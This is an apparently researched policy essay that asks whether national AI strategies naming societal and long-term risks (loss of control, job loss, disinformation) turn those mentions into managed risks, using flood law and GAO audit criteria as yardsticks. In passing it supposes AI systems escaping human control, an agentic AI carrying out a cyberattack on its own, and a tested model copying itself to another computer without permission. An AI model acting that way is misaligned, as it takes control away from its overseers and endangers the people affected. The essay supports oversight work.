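# Whether National AI Strategies That Name Long-Term and Societal Risks Lead to Risk Management

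## National AI strategies and how governments manage risk

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals and actions for artificial intelligence across a whole country. Governments give it various titles, such as action plan, strategic programme or policy framework. The policy researchers Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, count a document only if it is strictly about AI and covers an entire country. This excludes a general digital strategy with a chapter on AI, as well as a plan for a single sector or a single arm of the state, such as the armed forces.

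Canada published what most accounts treat as the first national AI strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed that year. The number of countries with a strategy rose to 49 by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, when Faveri and Bhasin searched for strategies in 205 countries, including some outside the United Nations. The 95 include about ten countries whose documents the researchers could not obtain. Another 30 strategies were then in preparation, and five more governments had called for one.

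Other counts are lower, partly because compilers define a strategy differently. The World Economic Forum's *How countries can build an effective AI strategy* (2022) cites a Stanford University figure of 32 countries for 2021, while Faveri and Bhasin count 49 for 2020. Rich countries moved first. By 2023 two thirds of developed economies had a strategy, compared with 12% of the least developed countries and 30% of other developing countries, according to eTrade for all, a partnership led by the UN's trade and development body. The gap has since begun to close. Emerging economies accounted for more than half of the strategies that governments adopted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Most of the larger economies have revised their first strategies or are doing so. The 74 strategies whose text Faveri and Bhasin coded focus mainly on economic aims, but the newer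 documents give more space to safety.

### Who writes a strategy, and what force it has

The best information on who writes national AI strategies comes from Europe. For *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed all 27 EU member states in 2024 and interviewed officials from 23 of them. Ministries for digitalisation, innovation, the economy or research usually lead the strategy, and several countries also give some of the work to the offices around the head of government. Civil-protection agencies, which plan for floods and blackouts, are not among the bodies listed.

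A national AI strategy records what the government of the day intends to do. It usually creates no duties that a court can enforce and authorises no spending. Funding may come separately or not at all. Of the 27 EU states, 24 had adopted a strategy by December 2024, but only 12 had a dedicated budget for one. The others paid for AI through individual ministries' projects or wider digital programmes. The OECD's *Tracking Europe's progress on AI* notes that outsiders have trouble telling how much of this spending goes to AI because governments do not label it consistently.

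Checks on whether governments carry out their strategies are also limited. More than half of the EU states told the OECD that they had evaluated their strategies, but relatively few had published the results. The World Economic Forum advised governments to write specific, measurable and time-bound objectives and to track them with indicators. Its example indicators were the numbers of AI scientists, publications, patents and graduates, along with computing power and venture capital. These all measure a country's AI capacity, not whether any risk has grown or shrunk.

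A count of national AI strategies measures only what governments say they intend to do. Stanford HAI warns that its own figures cover what governments have published, not how well they have carried it out. This matters especially for passages about risk. If a government promises to fund a research centre, others can check whether it was built, but a promise to take a danger seriously can be very hard to check.

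### Societal risks and long-term risks

A societal risk is a possible harm to society at large rather than to one user, such as a patient who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot. Widespread AI-made disinformation that erodes trust in elections, for example, also harms people who have never used the system. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* lists several societal risks: manipulation of public opinion, wider inequality, and the concentration of power in the few companies and countries that dominate AI development.

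*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a grid from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that rates a risk's scope (how many people it affects) separately from its severity (how badly it harms them). Scope ranges from one person, through a region or group, to all of humanity and then later generations. Severity ranges from barely noticeable, through endurable, to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. A societal risk is wide in scope but can have any severity, so a small loss of privacy for everyone is a societal risk even though it is endurable.

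A long-term risk is a possible harm that people expect mainly from later, more capable AI, or one that builds up over years. The most discussed example is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system. In everyday use the label "long-term" tends to carry extra baggage, as if it also meant speculative, or enormous, or both. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how writers on AI used the term and found four different things mixed together:

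- capabilities: whether the concern is with today's AI or with much more advanced systems;
- impacts: whether the effects come at once or far in the future;
- certainty: how well people understand the problem, or how speculative it is;
- extremity: how large the harm could be.

Each of the four is a matter of degree, and they don't always go together. Current AI can have long-term impacts, for instance if biased decision systems entrench inequality for generations.

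Confusing the severity, timing and certainty of AI risks has led to arguments at cross purposes. Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni objected that, according to a survey, experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Etzioni had answered a claim about severity with evidence about timing. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His objection was about certainty, that nobody yet knows enough to work on the problem usefully. A government deciding what to do about a risk has to consider all three, because settling one does not settle the others.

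A long-term risk can be likely, as job losses from automation show. These losses build up over years, and their full extent depends on systems that do not yet exist. Even so, *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper on cooperation between researchers of present and future AI, describes a general expectation that AI's effects on jobs, surveillance and military power will grow more disruptive as the technology improves.

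An AI-assisted attack on an electricity grid is a present risk that could be catastrophic. The OECD lists cyberattacks among ten risks that exist today, and mentions AI tools that can find weak points in energy grids. A long failure of power or water could kill many people. However, we cannot infer how probable such an attack is in a given year from the severity of the risk or from the fact that it already exists.

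A risk's severity affects how much a precaution is worth, its certainty affects whether officials should begin with research or with protective measures, and its time horizon determines how long they have to act. An official who reads "long-term" as "unlikely" will put off work that may need to begin a decade in advance.

### The risk-management cycle: river floods

Governments have long managed serious risks, usually in a cycle. Officials identify a risk, assess it, treat it, monitor the result, review the whole process, and then start again. Treating a risk means taking any step, beyond studying it, that makes the harm less likely or less severe.

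River flooding is a convenient case because European law spells out each step of managing it. *Directive 2007/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), known as the Floods Directive, defines flood risk as the probability of a flood combined with its potential harm to health, the environment, cultural heritage and the economy. Each member state appoints authorities for its river basins, and those authorities must produce a series of documents by fixed dates.

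| Step | Who does it | What they produce | First due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Basin authorities of the member state | Preliminary flood risk assessment; choice of areas with significant risk | December 2011 |
| Assess | The same authorities | Flood hazard maps and flood risk maps | December 2013 |
| Treat | The same authorities, together with neighbouring states on shared rivers | Flood risk management plan | December 2015 |
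| Monitor | The same authorities | Account of progress, with reasons for any measure not carried out | December 2021, in the updated plan |
| Review | Member states; European Commission | Updated assessments, maps and plans; Commission report to the European Parliament and the Council | From December 2018, every six years |

The authorities begin identifying flood risks by using existing records of past floods, land-use maps and studies of climate change to pick out the stretches of river that need closer assessment.

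The maps then make the risk specific enough for planners to use. A hazard map shows how far the water would reach and how deep it would be in different scenarios, including a flood with a return period of at least 100 years, which means it happens once a century or less often on average. A risk map adds the approximate number of inhabitants in the water's path, the kinds of business there and any plants that could leak pollutants. A once-a-century flood has a 1% chance of happening in any one year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That comes to about 4% over a four-year term of government and about 26% over a 30-year mortgage, so the same flood can look much less likely to a minister than to a homeowner.

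The management plan sets objectives and ranks the measures for reaching them. It has to cover prevention, protection and preparedness, for example by keeping new houses off the floodplain, raising a dike and improving the warning system. A state may not reduce its own flood risk by sending more water to a neighbour unless the two have agreed to it. The plan must also list the responsible authorities and describe how they will track progress. When they update the plan six years later, they have to explain every planned measure they did not take forward. The public can read all of these documents.

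The Rhine shows what the cycle can achieve on one river. The states along it have worked together in the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine (ICPR) since 1950, but the commission took on flood protection only in 1995, after major floods in 1993 and 1995 (ICPR, *2nd IFRMP 2021*, 2021). In January 1998 ministers adopted an Action Plan on Floods, under which the states would cut the risk of flood damage from its 1995 level by 10% by 2005 and by 25% by 2020. The ICPR measured the reductions and reviewed progress in 2005 and 2010. The states spent more than 14 billion euros between 1995 and 2020 and reached the 25% target, according to the ICPR's *Successes of the programme "Rhine 2020"*. Germany's environment ministry, the BMUV, mainly credits the new retention areas, which take in floodwater so that towns downstream stay dry.

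The Rhine states then set a new target of cutting flood risk by at least a further 15% between 2020 and 2040. The ICPR's *Mitigation of flood risks* explains that they did so even though climate change is raising the risk and more people are moving into areas the river can flood. The states also carried unfinished objectives from the old programme into the new one. The 25% figure is the commission's assessment of its own programme, and the commission had used a more qualitative method for 2000 and 2005. Readers who doubt the figure still know what the states promised, from what baseline and by when.

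Elsewhere the cycle runs less smoothly, even when the law requires it. EU member states had to adopt their second flood plans by March 2022, and many were late. The European Commission's 2025 report on how member states carry out the EU's water and flood laws says that the Commission opened legal proceedings against every state in breach. Its assessment still had to leave out six states' flood plans. In a summary, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that most of the plans it examined lacked quantitative targets, which made it hard to tell whether flood management was working. The legal duties made these failures visible and gave an outside body the power to act on them, but did not guarantee punctual or measurable plans.

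AI risks are harder to fit into this cycle than floods, for which authorities have decades of water-level records. Familiar kinds of AI harm are also recorded. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, holds more than 1,000 entries, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. No such record exists for loss of control, so nobody can calculate how often to expect it. Officials have to rely on tests of AI models, scenarios and expert judgement, some of which feed into national risk registers, the lists of serious dangers that governments publish. This uncertainty makes the second step difficult, but a government is still responsible for the other four, because officials can prepare for an event without knowing its probability.

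A ministry can name "loss of control" or "mass job loss" in an AI strategy without an estimate, a budget or a responsible official. Doing so begins the first step of risk management. Going further requires a signed assessment, funded measures and a deadline for reporting what became of those measures. How far through the risk management cycle do the statements in national AI strategies go?

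## What it means for a strategy to name a risk

A government can name a risk in a single word, or it can describe the danger at length and give a ministry a job to do about it. Four degrees of naming help to tell such statements apart:

- a passing mention: the risk appears in the text and nothing follows from it;
- a description of harm: the text explains how AI would do the damage, or who would suffer;
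- a ranking: the text shows where the risk stands beside other aims, such as economic growth;
- an attached action: the text commits someone to do something about the risk.

These degrees do not always build on one another. A government may attach an action to a risk it has barely described, or describe a risk in detail without attaching any action. One strategy can also contain all four degrees, so it makes more sense to grade individual passages than whole countries.

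### Mentioning a risk and describing it

In May 2026 the Singapore government updated the national AI strategy it had launched in December 2023. In the foreword Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, writes of "hard questions of sovereignty, competitiveness, jobs, and safety". The sentence mentions safety without specifying whose safety is at stake, which AI systems might threaten it or what would go wrong. It also contains no promise that Singapore could later be shown to have broken.

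The government is more specific about inequality, though its description of the harm is short. It warns of "K-shaped outcomes", in which a few businesses, workers and countries pull far ahead while the rest struggle to keep up. Its reason is that most firms that use AI are still experimenting with it, and few have earned returns across the whole business.

Singapore's update does not use the phrase "loss of control", although the United Kingdom had named the long-term risk of misaligned AI in its 2021 strategy. Singapore's officials are almost certainly aware of the subject, because they brought together more than 100 AI safety experts in April 2025 to agree on research priorities and held a second such meeting in May 2026. A missing phrase is therefore weak evidence that a government is ignoring a risk.

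*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), from the Cabinet Office, goes further in describing how harm would arise. It divides AI risks into technical, social and national security risks. Its example of a technical risk is "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions". Its examples of social risks are confusion over who is responsible for an AI system's actions, and effects on employment. Its example of a security risk is a cyberattack that AI carries out by itself.

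The plan connects all of these to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan, act, check the results and revise their plans without a person directing each step. In its account of a cyberattack, the AI finds a weakness in a computer system, works out how to attack it, carries out the attack and adjusts its approach as needed. An official who reads this can start to think about where to interrupt the attack. Japan's response is to use advanced AI to search critical government systems for weaknesses before attackers find them.

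The passages on employment are less detailed. They contain no estimate of how many jobs AI might affect, which ones, or how soon, so a labour ministry could not use them to decide how large a retraining programme should be.

### Ranking a risk against other aims

The United States' current strategy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It opens with a statement in which President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and describes this as a matter of national security. Its list of actions for speeding up innovation begins with removing "red tape and onerous regulation". Research on understanding and controlling AI systems is tenth, and a programme for testing them is eleventh. The order of a list is weak evidence of priority by itself, but this order is consistent with the plan's main title, *Winning the Race*.

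A strategy can name a risk without ranking it highly. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2025) welcomed a passage which warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Someone who searched the plan only for "long-term risk" could miss this passage, because people often treat the risks of very capable AI as long-term but the plan describes them as near.

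A strategy's leading aim also affects which version of a risk gets attention. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the plan's case for control research rests on the difficulty of using unpredictable AI in high-stakes national security work. This research could still help to prevent loss of control in general, since a method for keeping a military system within its orders might work elsewhere. A commentary in Insurance Journal (2025) criticises the plan for leaving out artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities in general. The plan includes research relevant to those systems but does not make them its subject.

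Japan ranks its goals less sharply. The government wants the country to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world", and the first of its four principles is to promote innovation while mitigating risks. That principle gives no guidance for when the two conflict. A clearer ranking would include a trade-off, such as requiring hospitals to wait for a safety test before they adopt a system, even if this slows adoption.

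### Attaching an action

Japan's plan lists the ministries responsible for each action and, where several share the work, usually marks the lead with a double circle. On employment, the Cabinet Office leads and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare takes part. The plan tells them to survey where AI replaces workers and where it complements them, then "continuously implement comprehensive measures" based on the results. This is much more than a passing mention, because the plan sets a task and names who is responsible for it. However, it defines only the survey. The measures that would protect workers depend on findings that do not exist yet, and the item has no deadline or budget.

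The plan is firmer about Japan's AI Safety Institute, the public body that evaluates AI models. The government intends to hire more technical staff for it, expand its ability to test models and prepare it to share information in a crisis. It also wants a mechanism for feeding test results into the ministries' own rules, which would connect risk assessment to risk treatment. The prime minister chairs the headquarters that follows up on this work, and every cabinet minister is a member. The government expects to revise the plan about once a year. Japan's Cabinet Office promises "appropriate benchmarks" for monitoring but leaves them to be set later.

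Singapore sets numerical targets for its actions on work. Over three years, the government aims to help 100,000 workers combine knowledge of their own field with AI skills, and to train 40,000 technology professionals. It is also merging two agencies so that one body handles both skills and job placement. Anyone can check in 2029 whether the 100,000 workers received their training, but that number won't measure the danger the government described, which was a gap between winners and losers.

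Many of China's binding rules on AI are outside its strategy. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus initiative in August 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes this initiative as one part of a wider set of rules. Regulations from 2022 and 2023 require companies that offer certain AI services to the public to meet duties on training data, security assessment and content. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label specified kinds of AI-made content, and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI from January 2026. A reader who assessed only the AI Plus initiative would miss binding duties that bear directly on manipulation and disinformation.

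### What 74 strategies have in common

A handful of examples cannot show how common each kind of naming is. Faveri and Bhasin studied a much larger final sample of 74 documents. They left out countries whose documents they could not obtain and those that had published in a language other than English. They counted the old and new versions of a revised strategy separately, so a country can appear more than once in the sample.

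The researchers read these strategies once to find recurring themes, which they turned into a codebook, a list of features to look for. The features fall into goals (what a government wants), approaches (how it means to get there) and principles (the values it promises to respect). The researchers then read every strategy again, copied passages that matched a feature into a spreadsheet, and finally gave each strategy a 1 for every feature it contained and a 0 for every one it lacked.

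| Feature | Type | Strategies (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security | Goal | 15 | 20% |

Almost every government endorses ethical AI, so the endorsement does little to distinguish one government from another. Fewer strategies include measures that would demand more of a government. Fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts ethical language without making commitments to match.

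The codebook's most relevant features for societal risks are "Anticipate and Address Labour Market Changes" and "Anticipate and Address Societal Changes", both under the heading of emerging AI challenges. The researchers do not discuss how many strategies contain either feature, although these counts would come closest to measuring how often governments name societal risks.

None of the codebook's 84 features is specifically about catastrophic risk or loss of control. Safety appears only in general terms, such as "Safe and Responsible AI". The researchers built the list from what they found in the documents, so the omission suggests that passages on catastrophic risk were uncommon, though not that there were none. The British passage on misaligned AI, for example, could only count under one of the general safety features.

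The study also mostly describes how governments wrote about AI before the public argument over advanced systems grew. By the researchers' count, governments published 51 of the 74 documents by the end of 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. Faveri and Bhasin suggest adding AI safety frameworks to the codebook in future work.

Yes-or-no coding also hides differences of degree. One government might write that it will watch how AI changes the labour market, while another sets up a fund for workers who lose their jobs. Both could receive a 1 for anticipating and addressing labour market changes. The wording of this feature combines studying a risk with treating it, but anyone interested in risk management needs to tell them apart.

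The researchers also report no test of whether two people reading the same strategy would give it the same codes. This matters little for a feature found in 71 documents, but a disagreement over five documents could change the count by a third for a feature found in 15.

Excluding strategies in other languages is a less serious problem for the main result. The article reports 11 exclusions, but its appendix marks the strategies of 20 countries as non-English, including Argentina, Indonesia and Switzerland. If 20 strategies were excluded, one per country, and none endorsed ethical AI, including them would lower the share that did from 92% to 72%. If all 20 had a national security goal, including them would raise the share with such a goal from 20% to 37%. Even if both were true, ethical language would still be about twice as common as security goals. The exclusion could matter much more for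 rare passages, because any detailed discussion of catastrophic risk in Spanish or Indonesian would be missing from the data.

### African strategies and present harms

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, used finer categories on a smaller sample. They read the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union, as well as 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the Union issued from 2023 to 2026.

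AI safety concerns can be divided into proximate and structural risks. Proximate risks come from AI systems already in use and include disinformation, surveillance, biased decisions and cybercrime. Structural risks take longer to develop and are harder for one country to control. They include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the weakening of democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

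The researchers rated all 14 strategies "high" for their emphasis on development. Attention to safety varied widely, and where governments discussed it, they focused overwhelmingly on proximate risks. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risks. Kenya's treats job losses and the power of large technology platforms as governance problems, and platform power comes close to a structural risk. Otherwise, the researchers found little on structural risks in the strategies or public statements.

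One explanation is that safety is a luxury, which governments short of money for schools, hospitals and electricity put off. Iluobe and Selvan partly accept this but object that many of the harms are already happening. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for instance, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. This objection works well for disinformation but is weaker for misaligned advanced AI, where a government with few specialists and no AI developers of its own has less to gain from acting alone.

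The researchers also rated each strategy's depth, meaning how specific it is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. The ratings barely vary, so they are little help in comparing how seriously governments intend to act.

| Attention to safety | Strategies | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Substantive |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | Substantive |
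| Medium | South Africa | Substantive |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Senegal, Zambia | Substantive |
| Low | Mauritania | Moderate |

Thirteen of the 14 strategies are rated "substantive", including five with low attention to safety. Because nearly all of them receive this rating, it cannot distinguish governments that follow through from those that do not. The rating also applies to the document as a whole, so a strategy may be precise about data centres but vague about job losses and still count as substantive.

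Iluobe and Selvan caution that the strategies suffer from an "abundance bias", meaning that governments describe more than they have the means to carry out in the near future. Their ratings give this some support. They rated both the strategy and leaders' public statements for nine countries. The strategy scored higher on safety than the statements in four of them (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda), and lower only in South Africa. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high and its leaders' statements low. The gap may exist because specialists write the strategies while ministers give speeches to investors. With so few statements per country, it could also be due to the occasion of one or two speeches.

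### Grading a passage instead of ticking a box

The evaluation framework by Prabhakar and colleagues replaces the yes-or-no code with a five-point scale. It has 25 criteria in five categories, and each criterion contains narrower questions. One question is whether a country's policy addresses societal risks "such as job displacement, inequality, social manipulation, and erosion of trust". The table shows the framework's general labels beside the scale for this question.

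| Score | General label | Societal risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent | The policy does not consider them |
| 2 | Minimal or vague | The policy mentions them without detail |
| 3 | Basic or partial | There are some guidelines for addressing them |
| 4 | Substantial or clear | There are clear guidelines and requirements for reducing them |
| 5 | Comprehensive or specified | There is a full framework, with public engagement and assessments of social impact |

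An evaluator must choose the highest score whose description the evidence supports as a whole, and must cite the provision behind it. If the available documents do not settle the question, the evaluator marks it "not scorable" instead of giving a 1. Otherwise, a government that publishes little, or in a language the evaluator cannot read, would appear to have no policy.

Japan's passage on employment is a good test of the scale. It scores 3, for a concrete provision with important parts missing. It rates above 1 because the government considers the risk, and above 2 because it backs the mention with a lead ministry and a defined survey. It falls short of 4 because it doesn't require anyone to reduce job losses. A strict evaluator could still argue for 2 because a survey is not a guideline for addressing the risk. The foreword to Singapore's update, taken alone, would more clearly score 2.

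The framework scores whole sets of policies, so Japan's final score would also depend on its actions against disinformation and inequality, and on the law under which the government wrote the plan. Legal force is scored on a separate scale, where a national strategy by itself gets 1 out of 5 and a broad statute with strong enforcement powers gets 5. Japan's employment passage could therefore get a middling score for content and the lowest score for legal force.

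The overall score is much less informative than the individual ones. It is a weighted average in which each category counts for 20%. The range of risks that a policy addresses is one of five equal criteria in its category, and societal risks are one of four equal questions within that criterion. Their weight in the total is therefore

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.01,

or 1%. A country that went from ignoring societal risks to having a full framework for them would climb four points on this question and only 0.04 points overall, if nothing else changed. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to begin with the category results for this kind of reason. They have not yet applied the framework to any country's complete set of policies, so nobody knows how often independent evaluators would agree.

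Scoring a whole set of policies does capture risks that governments handle outside their AI strategies. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that so few AI strategies have national security goals because governments may set those goals elsewhere, and point to Canada's *Defence Industrial Strategy* of 2026, which covers AI throughout. They count 15 governments that put security goals in their AI strategies, and the number that have such goals in any policy is probably higher. Governments may also address catastrophic risks outside their AI strategies, because a defence or interior ministry would naturally plan for AI-assisted attacks on a power grid.

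Agencies don't publish all the evidence of what governments do, so even a complete set of public documents has gaps. Prabhakar and colleagues expect their method to err in both directions. It may underrate an agency that works well without detailed published rules and overrate a carefully drafted law that nobody enforces.

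## How to tell a stated concern from a working commitment

A national AI strategy might contain the sentence "we will monitor the risk of losing control of advanced AI". To judge whether anyone will do the monitoring, a reader needs to know who has the job, what they must produce and by when, how much money they have, and what they will do if they find a problem. An overall score for the country's AI policy won't show these details. Auditors were asking about such details in other national strategies long before governments wrote any about AI.

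### What American auditors looked for in 2004

Between July 2002 and February 2003 the US government published seven national strategies that dealt wholly or partly with terrorism, on subjects from money laundering to weapons of mass destruction. A congressional subcommittee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, what an effective national strategy contains and whether these seven measured up. No accepted list existed, according to GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2004), so the auditors made one from laws, planning guidance, the findings of national commissions and their own earlier work. They settled on six desirable characteristics:

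- purpose, scope and methodology: why the government wrote the strategy, what it covers and how officials drew it up;
- problem definition and risk assessment: what the threat is, and which people or systems are vulnerable to it;
- goals, activities and performance measures: what the government wants to achieve, in what order, by when, and how anyone will know;
- resources, investments and risk management: what the strategy will cost, who pays, and where money would reduce the risk most;
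- roles, responsibilities and coordination: who leads, who helps, and who settles disputes;
- integration and implementation: how the strategy fits with other strategies and with the plans of the agencies that must carry it out.

The auditors marked generously, giving a strategy full marks on a characteristic if it explicitly mentioned every element, even without detail. None of the seven strategies got full marks for goals, resources or implementation. They listed many activities but generally left out priorities, milestones and performance measures, and none included an estimate of its cost. Two often assigned tasks to "the United States" instead of to a particular agency. The National Security Strategy did not address five of the six characteristics.

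GAO judged the strategy documents and did not test whether strategies with more of these characteristics achieved more. It also thought a very broad strategy could reasonably contain fewer specifics than a narrow one. The practical argument for the list is that without milestones and a lead agency, Congress can't tell whether the work is late or whom to ask about it.

### Eight tests for a single promise

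GAO's six characteristics describe whole documents, but most of them can also be used to test a single promise about a single risk. The table adds a test that is not on GAO's list, which is whether the promise states a condition that triggers action.

| Test | Evidence that passes | Evidence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | A named post or body must answer for the risk | "The government" or "we" will act |
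| Defined task | Someone must produce a particular thing, such as a written assessment | Officials will "explore", "consider" or "work with partners" |
| Money | A sum for this task | A total for AI as a whole |
| Deadline | A date by which the task must be finished | "In due course" |
| Authority to act | The owner can demand information, direct other bodies or stop an activity | The owner can only call meetings |
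| Measure of progress | A finding that officials can compare with a starting point | A count of something unrelated to the risk, such as AI patents |
| Public reporting | A regular published account of this promise, including any failure | A general report that can leave the promise out |
| Trigger | A stated event that obliges someone to act | Officials will "keep developments under review" |

A risk can lose its owner when a government reorganises. Hungary's 2020 strategy made the Ministry of Innovation and Technology responsible for coordination, but *Hungary and AI* (Ferenczy, 2025) describes fragmented execution after the government reorganised its ministries. The test for whether a risk has an owner therefore needs repeating after each reorganisation.

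A task is clearly defined if two fair-minded people would agree on whether it has been completed. The Hungarian government promised to open at least 100 public data sets by 31 January 2022, which anyone could check by counting them. Its goal for AI in medical diagnosis also had a deadline, but only for drafting a "detailed action plan". The government could meet that deadline without anything changing for patients.

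Funding is hard to trace. Ferenczy examined 22 of the strategy's 71 goals, chosen because they were relatively specific and measurable, and found public financial data for only half of them. Three projects accounted for 98% of the funding he could document. Anyone who looked only at the estimated national total of 4.65 billion euros would have thought the whole strategy was well funded. Ferenczy did not have access to internal government papers, so some of the other goals may have had funding he couldn't see.

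Authority matters especially for AI because private companies build the most capable systems. GAO noted a similar difficulty in 2004 with federal strategies, which relied on many organisations that the government did not control. An official who has to assess an advanced model depends on the company's goodwill if they cannot require it to hand over test results. Authority inside government also matters, because ministries may keep telling a coordinating office that they are too busy if it has no say over their budgets.

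National AI strategies are particularly weak on measures of progress. In *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) studied how Brazil could track its own strategy. They looked for 56 indicators from a Brazilian research organisation in the strategies of 12 other countries. Only five of these countries (Argentina, Canada, Germany, Mexico and South Korea) used indicators systematically. The researchers kept the common indicators, added new ones from those five strategies, and ended up with 30 that Brazil could feasibly collect.

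None of the 30 indicators measures whether a risk has fallen. Most count things like researchers, patents, start-ups, courses and investment. The two closest to risk are a scale of public feeling about AI and an item called "ethical pillars in AI". This is partly because the method mostly picks out what governments already count, so the result also suggests that governments rarely count anything else.

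The risk of loss of control may be impossible to measure directly, since nobody knows its starting level. Officials could still measure things that ought to affect it, such as the share of the most capable models that a public body tests before release, or how long it takes in an exercise to reach someone who can order a system shut down. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) reports that the more coherent strategies use "balanced indicator systems", which track both milestones and outcomes, and that governments usually review these strategies every 12 to 24 months.

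A trigger is useful when nobody knows when a danger will arrive. Officials can set a deadline for writing an assessment, but not for the arrival of an AI system that can evade human control, which could come in two years or in twenty. River authorities handle the same problem by deciding in advance at what water level they will issue a warning. Similarly, if a tested AI model copies itself to another computer without permission, a rule might require a named minister to decide within a week whether to restrict it. Without such a rule, officials have to argue about what counts as serious after the problem has begun.

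Counting how many tests a strategy passes would be misleading, because the tests are not interchangeable and a large budget, for example, cannot make up for the absence of a task. It also helps to apply each test twice, first to the promise and later to what was done, because officials can ignore a deadline that a strategy sets, and a vague promise can still lead to careful work.

### Policies that stay on paper, and policies that miss their purpose

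Researchers who study organisations call a lasting gap between stated policy and practice decoupling. The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which describes organisations that adopt a formal structure to look modern and rational while their everyday work does not change. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of gap that are easy to confuse.

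In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. For example, Hungary's strategy called for a review every two years, but Ferenczy found none after 2020. British public bodies have systems for assessing the impact of algorithms and auditing them, but *Fault Lines* (2026) describes the use of these systems as sporadic, often with no rigorous public reporting and no means of redress for people harmed by a decision.

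In means–ends decoupling, people carry out a policy faithfully but it doesn't achieve the intended result. Bromley and Powell think this has become the more common and consequential of the two kinds of decoupling, because outside pressure now pushes organisations to do what their policies say. Where the link between an activity and its purpose is hard to see, they expect organisations to grow more complex, reform themselves endlessly and divert resources from their main goals.

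*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes how measurement changed the work of an aid organisation concerned with energy, food, water and poverty in Asia. Donors wanted proof that it spent their money well, so its British head office introduced a single measure, the number of people who benefited. Staff in Asia then repeated projects that produced high numbers and gave up small experiments designed for local conditions. They also avoided campaigning for policy changes, because the beneficiaries are hard to count. They built more toilets, but there was hardly any evidence that people's health improved. The director for Asia told the researchers that it was a success story "in the books" but "for us it's a failure".

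The same could easily happen with AI risk. A government might promise to test 20 models a year and do so, while its testers choose harmless models that are easy to obtain. It would still meet the criteria for task, deadline and reporting. Only a measure connected to the danger would reveal the problem, and governments find that kind hardest to design.

Ramoglou and colleagues also question whether policymakers always want people to carry out their policies. In what they call the "institutional game", officials announce a demand but silently expect organisations to comply only for show. This symbolic policy differs from decoupling because it concerns what policymakers intended. It can go wrong when organisations take the demand literally. The researchers limit their argument to auditing and accounting practices and explicitly exclude ethical commitments, so applying it to AI safety promises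 goes further than they do.

Intentions are also very hard to establish from outside government. If a promise about AI risk has no owner and no budget, ministers may have intended it only as a gesture. They may equally have been sincere, but lost an argument with the finance ministry or failed to hire anyone who understood the subject. The eight tests can show that a promise is weak, but finding out why would take internal papers or interviews.

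### Why vague wording gets agreed

Several ministries with different aims usually have to approve a national strategy. An economy ministry may fear that talk of catastrophe will put off investors, while a security agency may fear that nobody is preparing for one. Both can sign a sentence saying that the government takes the risk seriously, because each can interpret it in its own way and neither has to give up staff, money or control of a policy.

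The disagreement returns when officials have to carry out the strategy. If the text names no lead ministry, each ministry can assume another is responsible. If it sets no priority, officials will put the task behind those with deadlines. GAO gave a clear example of such wording from the American strategy on weapons of mass destruction, which called for a "comprehensive strategy to counter the WMD threat in all of its dimensions". No agency could object to that wording or work out from it what to do.

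Still, vagueness is sometimes honest. Officials who don't yet understand a danger shouldn't invent a precise target, and as the aid organisation found, a bad target can be worse than none. GAO accepted that even general statements added value after the 2001 attacks, when so much had to be done quickly. A vague strategy should then be judged by whether details follow. In December 2003, ten months after the last of the seven strategies, the White House issued two directives that set priorities and milestones and assigned responsibilities. One required a national plan for protecting critical infrastructure by December 2004.

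### The British strategy of September 2021

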